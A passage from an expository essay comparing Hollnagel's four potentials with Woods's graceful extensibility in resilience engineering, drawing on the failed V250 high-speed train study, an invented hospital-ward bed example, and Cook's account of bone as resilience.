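There are two partial ways round this. One is to watch how hard people are working to keep results steady, since Woods expects the effort to rise as capacity runs out. If a ward's results have not changed but its nurses have stopped taking breaks, it is closer to saturation than it was. The other is to look for the limits on purpose. Woods describes companies running large web services that "embrace" small failures, even during important periods, because these reveal what their systems and staff can handle. Some engineers deliberately introduce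 faults into live services. This is the closest an organisation comes to pulling on the steel bar. Hospitals have much less freedom to do this with patients, though they can run exercises.

### A test on a failed train

The V250 was a high-speed train built to run between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered commercial service on 9 December 2012, after a project lasting more than eleven years. On 17 January 2013, the operators withdrew every train after ice caused one to lose a base plate and others kept breaking down. They had also cancelled the existing train service on the route, so they had no backup.

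Moerman and colleagues chose the V250 as an example of failed sustained adaptability. Plenty of documents were available because the Dutch parliament had held an inquiry. They used pattern matching, in which researchers write down the pattern they would expect from a theory and compare it with what they find in a case. They divided Woods's ten statements into 24 sub-patterns. One researcher labelled passages in reports, internal memos and videos, producing 430 coded items, then narrowed these to 176 that were relevant to the theory.

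Much of what they found fits Woods's account of networks. The operators had little experience of designing high-speed trains, so they passed on the risk by signing a turnkey contract, which made the manufacturer responsible for the trains until they were ready for use. But the contract limited the operators' ability to monitor design and testing, so they could not prepare early for problems with maintenance and operation. The manufacturer also did not tell the others about all the defects it knew of.

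Other findings match the patterns of breakdown. The operators set up a helpdesk for drivers and put more support staff on platforms, but problems multiplied faster than the operators could agree on solutions and carry them out. Over-optimism affected every phase, up to and including the decision to start in winter with trains that had been failing in trials.

Moerman and colleagues judged that 21 of the 24 sub-patterns matched. The three that did not were the existence of capacity for maneuver as a general parameter, the definition of risk by how much of that capacity is in use and how much remains, and the distinction between base and extended adaptive capacity. They found the first mismatch understandable because the parameter "currently lacks measurability". All three belong to the part of the theory that would make measurement possible. The team still recommends that organisations adopt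 capacity for maneuver as a performance indicator, though this would first require a way to measure it.

### How much the matches are worth

The scoring was not consistent. One sub-pattern is that being in control means managing the risk of saturation. The team marked it as observed because the organisations practised traditional risk management, while noting that this "does not reflect the risk of saturation" as Woods proposes it. Another is that units must invest effort in correcting their picture of their own capacity. The team counted this as a match because the organisations had paid too little attention to how trains and track would work together. Yet when some of them gave no thought to extended adaptive capacity, the team counted that as a mismatch. A stricter or more generous reader could have reached a number far from 21.

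Some matches also rest on only three or four passages. S1, on the limits of every unit, and S8, on the local position of units, each account for 2 per cent of the 176 items.

Moerman and colleagues call their study a first attempt and ask for more cases. They acknowledge that confirmation bias is possible, since one researcher did all the coding and no independent second researcher checked it, although the railway company reviewed the result. They also did not compare the case with any other theory. Someone who blamed the failure on a badly drafted contract and wishful thinking would expect to find most of the same passages.

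Woods wants to explain why some systems keep adapting and others do not, but a single failed project also cannot show what a successful one does differently. If the same researcher found 21 matches in a train that entered service smoothly, the matches would not explain why the V250 failed.

Some of the statements would fit almost anything. A railway project's records could hardly contradict the claim that every organisation has limits, or that no organisation sees everything. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), an admiring blog post, grants that the two assumptions "sound banal" but defends them because designers so often forget them. That is a good defence of the theory as a checklist. A planner who had taken S2 seriously might have kept the old train service running for another winter. But a useful reminder is not necessarily a discovery, and finding that a failed project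 ignored it does not test the reasoning that leads from the assumptions to the other statements.

S7 is more falsifiable, because Woods claims that improving base capacity in isolation takes resources away from extended capacity. Researchers could compare hospitals that cut spare beds and staff to save money with similar hospitals that did not. If both groups coped equally well with the next large surge of patients, the result would count against Woods's claim. Similarly, if units regularly collapsed without any earlier sign of strain, that would count against the claim that effort rises before performance falls.

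## Where do the two accounts conflict, and how have others compared them?

Hollnagel would ask the staff of an emergency department about the four potentials, and Woods would ask how much capacity they had left.

| | Hollnagel | Woods |
|---|---|---|
| What resilience is | A way of performing, in which an organisation functions as required | The opposite of brittleness: the ability to extend the capacity to adapt when surprise challenges its limits |
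| Which events count | Expected and unexpected ones, including opportunities | Those that do not fit the system's plans, however often they happen |
| What he studies | An organisation as a whole | Units of adaptive behaviour and the networks they form |
| What he would measure | The four potentials, as staff rate them | Capacity for maneuver, compared with present and future demands |
| What failure looks like | Required operations stop or suffer, or an opportunity goes unused | Performance collapses suddenly once capacity runs out |

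Some of these differences turn out to be smaller than they look.

### Do expected events count?

In the software podcast episode *Resilience engineering with Lorin Hochstein*, Marick describes two emergencies from his wife's work as a vet. In one, a large cow got loose in the ward, and she told him to climb a wall while the staff herded it into a stall. In the other, a lorry full of cattle overturned on the highway, the only time that happened in thirty-odd years. The vets had to decide which animals to save, and local farmers brought trailers to carry the survivors.

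Marick called events like the loose cow "unexceptional" because the staff knew how to deal with them. His guest Hochstein, a software engineer who used to manage incidents at Netflix, agreed that resilience concerns cases that nobody designed the system to handle. On this view, which follows Woods, the clinic needed resilience only for the overturned lorry. Hollnagel's definition covers "both expected and unexpected conditions", so for him the clinic performed resiliently both times.

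Woods would use the term "robustness" for a prepared response to a foreseen event. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Engineering - Theoretical and Practical Reflections on a 20-Year Journey*, report that he finds it misleading to mix robustness with resilience, since robustness is already a well-established term. In slides that the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), put online, he warned that systems can be "reliable and brittle". A clinic would be both if it had caught a hundred loose cows but could not cope with the lorry.

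However, Hollnagel wants organisations to cope with both kinds of event, so a clinic that could handle only foreseen emergencies would meet neither his definition nor Woods's. They disagree about a clinic that handles the lorry very well but keeps losing ordinary test results. Woods could credit it with graceful extensibility, but Hollnagel could not call its performance resilient.

A single response often combines prepared actions with adaptation. Lundberg and Johansson (2015), in *Systemic resilience model*, note that Swedish emergency services often keep "canned" responses to specific events, which they send out at once and adjust as they learn more. To apply Woods's distinction, an analyst must decide where the prepared part ends. Hollnagel's account doesn't require that decision, but a high rating for responding may then mainly reflect listed events with prepared responses. An assessor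 could avoid this by asking separately about unlisted events.

### Is brittleness the opposite of resilience?

Woods introduced the term graceful extensibility because people used "resilience" in too many ways, and he wanted a name for whatever overcomes the risk of brittle failure. His term is therefore defined partly by its contrast with brittleness. In his essay *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel rejects definitions built on an "X versus Y" dichotomy, mentioning early discussions of resilience versus robustness and resilience versus brittleness. He wants researchers to work out what resilient performance is rather than what it is not.

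Hollnagel (2019) made the same complaint in the abstract of his talk, *Advancing resilient performance*, at the Resilience Engineering Association's symposium in Kalmar, Sweden, in June 2019. He wrote that people had at first thought of resilience "in a binary fashion", as the counterpart of brittleness. He said this led people to apply fixes with little understanding of causes, and called binary thinking "easy on the mind" but usually misleading.

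Neither text names Woods. The complaint applies to his definition all the same, since he had contrasted resilience with brittleness from 2006 onwards.

This objection is not fatal, because opposites such as hot and cold can have a range between them. Woods treats brittleness as a matter of degree, since a unit is brittle when it has too little graceful extensibility for the risk it faces. Hollnagel himself also relies on sharp contrasts, most obviously between Safety-I and Safety-II.

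Hollnagel's point about opportunities is a better argument. A haulage firm that misses the chance to win customers when a rival closes has not collapsed, so an analyst who looks only for brittleness would find nothing wrong with it.

Woods's approach has the advantage that comparing successes with failures can reveal what made the difference, which studying successes alone cannot. Woods cites a military history by Meir Finkel that matches cases of armies adapting to surprise with cases of armies proving brittle. Herrera and colleagues report a related criticism of Safety-II, by Haavik and others, that nobody can study what goes well without understanding what goes wrong.

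Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, partly agree with both Hollnagel and Woods. Their glossary defines 91 terms for people who protect infrastructure such as power grids. They hold that resilience has no true opposite but list brittleness as the opposite of graceful extensibility. They can hold both views because they treat graceful extensibility as only one part of resilience.

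They also found that few others in their field discuss brittleness. In April 2021 they searched a database of research articles for "resilience" together with "brittle" and got 64 results. All but three came from materials science, construction mechanics or ecology.

### Everyday work and surprise

Hollnagel and Woods are both concerned with everyday work and with unexpected events. Woods considers trouble an ordinary part of work. In *Resilience is a Verb*, he rejects the idea that plans rarely break down, and points out that even the best web companies often have outages or narrowly avoid them. Organisations usually investigate only events that caused or nearly caused serious harm or loss. Woods wants them to study "how systems work well usually despite difficulties", which is close to what Hollnagel recommends under the name of Safety-II. Hollnagel also thinks that no system survives for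 long unless it can react to events, especially unexpected ones.

Hollnagel and Woods also both mention opportunities. Woods defines adaptive capacity to cover future opportunities as well as disruptions, and he warns that strict compliance makes it harder for staff to take opportunities. But they matter less in his theory than in Hollnagel's definition, because the main danger he describes is running out of capacity.

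The remaining difference is where each man expects to learn most. In the earlier example, a nurse fills in discharge papers before the last test result arrives. Hollnagel would study this on any day, because nurses do it all the time and it explains good results as well as bad ones. Woods would be more interested in a day when two colleagues are ill and the laboratory is running late, because the nurses then have to give up some goals to protect others, and an observer can see how they choose.

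Ordinary days are plentiful, but if Woods is right that units perform differently near saturation, a researcher who watches only ordinary days may misjudge how a ward behaves under stress. Surprises reveal more about a ward's limits, but they are less common and no two are alike, so it is harder to generalise from them.

### Woods's links to the four potentials

Woods has tried at least twice to connect his ideas with Hollnagel's. At the fifth resilience engineering symposium, in the Netherlands in 2013, he, Chan and Wreathall presented a paper called "The stress–strain model of resilience operationalizes the four cornerstones of resilience engineering". Operationalising an idea means specifying what someone would observe if it were present. "Cornerstones" was Hollnagel's earlier name for the potentials.

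The graph of demand against stretch makes the potentials easier to recognise in a particular case. An observer could look for monitoring, for example, by checking whether managers notice that staff have started to fill gaps in the plans. An organisation that learns from a near-collapse might restructure before demand rises that far again. But the graph does not measure the potentials, because its axes have no agreed units.

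In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods credits Hollnagel with the idea behind the title, then lists four capacities: to anticipate, to synchronise, to be ready to respond and to learn proactively. Three of them resemble Hollnagel's potentials, but Woods has synchronising where Hollnagel has monitoring. Woods uses "synchronising" to mean adjusting how people in different roles and at different levels coordinate, so that they keep pace with events.

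Woods describes anticipating as "seeing developing signs of trouble ahead", much of which Hollnagel would call monitoring. Hollnagel's idea of anticipating also includes developments that have not yet given any sign of trouble.

Synchronising has no direct counterpart among Hollnagel's four potentials. Woods includes it because he ties his capacities to the ways systems break down, one of which is units working at cross-purposes. Hollnagel did not derive his list this way. According to Herrera and colleagues, he bases it on pragmatic reasoning rather than data, and he has considered adding potentials to plan, communicate and adapt. Of these, the potential to communicate would come closest to synchronising.

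Elsewhere in the same paper, Woods gives a different list of four things that organisations need in order to keep adapting: initiative, reciprocity, first-hand experience of surprise, and proactive learning. He thinks that if people on the front line have too little initiative, nobody acts when the plan fails, but if they have too much and no direction, they get in one another's way. Reciprocity takes at least two units, whereas an organisation could have all four of Hollnagel's potentials on its own.

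### A ward that scores well and runs out of beds

An invented example shows why this matters. The staff of a hospital ward complete a RAG and rate the ward 4 out of 5 on every potential. The ward has three free beds, can open two more and can borrow four from the ward next door:

3 + 2 + 4 = 9

A coach crash then brings in eight patients, and the ward takes them all with one place to spare. If the ward next door is full that evening, the sum is different:

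3 + 2 + 0 = 5

The ward saturates after five patients, leaving three with nowhere to go. Its ratings are the same in both cases because nothing inside the ward has changed.

RAG questions might have revealed this problem, depending on their wording. The staff could honestly have said yes if asked whether the ward had enough resources for a surge, but they would have discovered the problem if asked how many patients they could take without help from next door. Hollnagel could fairly blame this failure on poorly tailored questions. The method can expose an untested assumption, as it did about emergency resources at the department in Taiwan.

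Even a good RAG question would show only that the ward depends on its neighbour. The number of free beds next door changes by the hour, too fast for anyone to repeat a RAG each time, so somebody has to ring the other ward to find out how many are free tonight. But a count of beds doesn't show whether the staff will make that call. A ward with nine beds whose staff react late may do worse than a ward with eight whose staff react at once.

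Suppose a third ward is relying on the same four beds. Staff in both borrowing wards are right that they could borrow them, but a manager who adds up the two wards' capacities counts those beds twice. Separate RAGs or bed counts for each ward would not reveal this. Somebody would have to assess the hospital as a whole, as Hollnagel's approach allows, or trace which wards rely on which, as Woods's theory suggests.

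Herrera and colleagues describe Cook and Long's study of this kind of sharing in an internet business. Participants compared difficult incidents in which people had needed to share capacity at short notice, and used what they learned to distribute capacity better.

### How others have compared them

Direct comparisons are rare, and none of the works below applies both accounts to the same case to see which explains more.

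Herrera and colleagues, in their review of the field's first twenty years, simply describe Hollnagel's four potentials in one section and Woods's graceful extensibility in another. In their abstract they combine the two accounts, saying that researchers now view resilience as a "verb", which is Woods's slogan, and as an ability to perform under varying conditions and respond to opportunities, which is Hollnagel's definition. A newcomer could easily conclude that the two men share one theory.

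Mentges and colleagues make graceful extensibility one aspect of adaptive capacity, alongside others such as anticipation and flexibility. They define adaptive capacity more narrowly than Woods does, as the ability to learn from past disruptions and prepare for future ones, which an organisation uses mainly between disruptions. They class skilled improvisation during a disruption as "resourcefulness" instead. Woods's emergency department, which finds new staff and space while patients are still arriving, would therefore be an example of resourcefulness as much as of graceful extensibility. Mentges and colleagues also divide Hollnagel's potentials, placing monitoring under the capacity to absorb a shock and anticipation under the capacity to adapt.

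Lundberg and Johansson instead build a combined model to explain how resilience can mean both resisting change and adapting to it. In their model, a resilient system protects its core goals while it changes or gives up others. In a storm, for instance, a town keeps trying to protect its citizens but may reorganise who does what. They add two things to Hollnagel's four potentials: recovery, which comes from disaster research, and self-monitoring. Their model came out three years before Woods's theory, so it does not combine the two accounts as they now stand. But self-monitoring resembles Woods's later claim that units must keep correcting their picture of their own capacity.

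Healthcare researchers mostly follow Hollnagel. Ellis, Saba and colleagues (2023), in *The rise of resilient healthcare research during COVID-19*, adopted his definition and reviewed 50 studies from the pandemic. They sorted what had helped into eight capacities. The most common was structure, which covers things like equipment, technology and staff. Coordination and communication were also among the eight, so healthcare researchers include something like Woods's synchronising, though they didn't take it from him.

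Ellis and colleagues also found that constant adaptation could harm health workers physically and emotionally, and could disrupt routine care. Anyone who judges resilience only by whether operations continued could miss these harms. Woods's attention to the extra effort behind steady results would help detect them, as would Hollnagel's insistence on studying work as done.

Several writers on software prefer Woods. On his blog Kitchen Soap (2015), Allspaw warned against starting from a model such as Hollnagel's four cornerstones and then looking for data "to fill in those buckets", which he said was not science. He thought resilience was closer to Woods's graceful extensibility. But people can fit data to Woods's categories just as easily, as the generous scoring of the V250 case showed.

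Hochstein's reading list shows that he prefers Woods's account of resilience. The list has only two papers under the heading "What we mean by 'resilience'", both by Woods, and puts Hollnagel's Safety-II under a heading about safety. Hochstein does not argue against Hollnagel, and he includes Safety-II among the field's big ideas.

On his blog, Surfing Complexity, he explains why graceful extensibility suits software. Engineers tend to think of the system as only the hardware and software, so they conclude that it failed when people have to step in. If the people are part of the system, it has adapted. He told Marick about an incident at Netflix in which corrupted data forced engineers to redeploy a very large number of services with tools that could handle only one at a time. They gathered in a room, listed the services in a shared spreadsheet and contacted the owner of each.

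The physician Richard Cook, who wrote several papers with Woods, went further in *The Bone Talk* (2020). He argued that bone is the "archetype" of resilience, rather than a model or metaphor for it, and called its resilience "Woodsian". Without a central controller, the body continually breaks down old bone and builds new bone along the lines of mechanical strain, replacing the adult skeleton about every ten years. This lifelong remodelling is Cook's example of sustained adaptability. When a bone breaks, the body extends the same process with additional mechanisms, which he regarded as graceful extensibility.

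Bone fits Hollnagel's account less well. It responds to strain, and arguably monitors and learns from it, but it prepares only for loads like those it has already borne. It would not count as resilient by his standard because it lacks the potential to anticipate. Bone does not fit all of Woods's work either, since *Resilience is a Verb* also lists anticipating.

Cook used bone to distinguish two kinds of resilience engineering. One is like setting a fracture, which relies on the body's existing ability to heal. People were doing this with splints some 3,500 years ago. The other is like prescribing one of the newer osteoporosis drugs to change the bone remodelling process itself, which requires a much deeper understanding and creates new hazards.

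Cook (2019), in *Bone is resilience and demonstrates two ways to engineer resilience*, had presented the same idea at the Kalmar symposium where Hollnagel complained about fixes made with little understanding of causes. The splint is a counterexample to that complaint, because it worked for thousands of years before anyone knew how bone cells repair a break. Doctors did, however, need to know that the broken ends had to be aligned and kept still.
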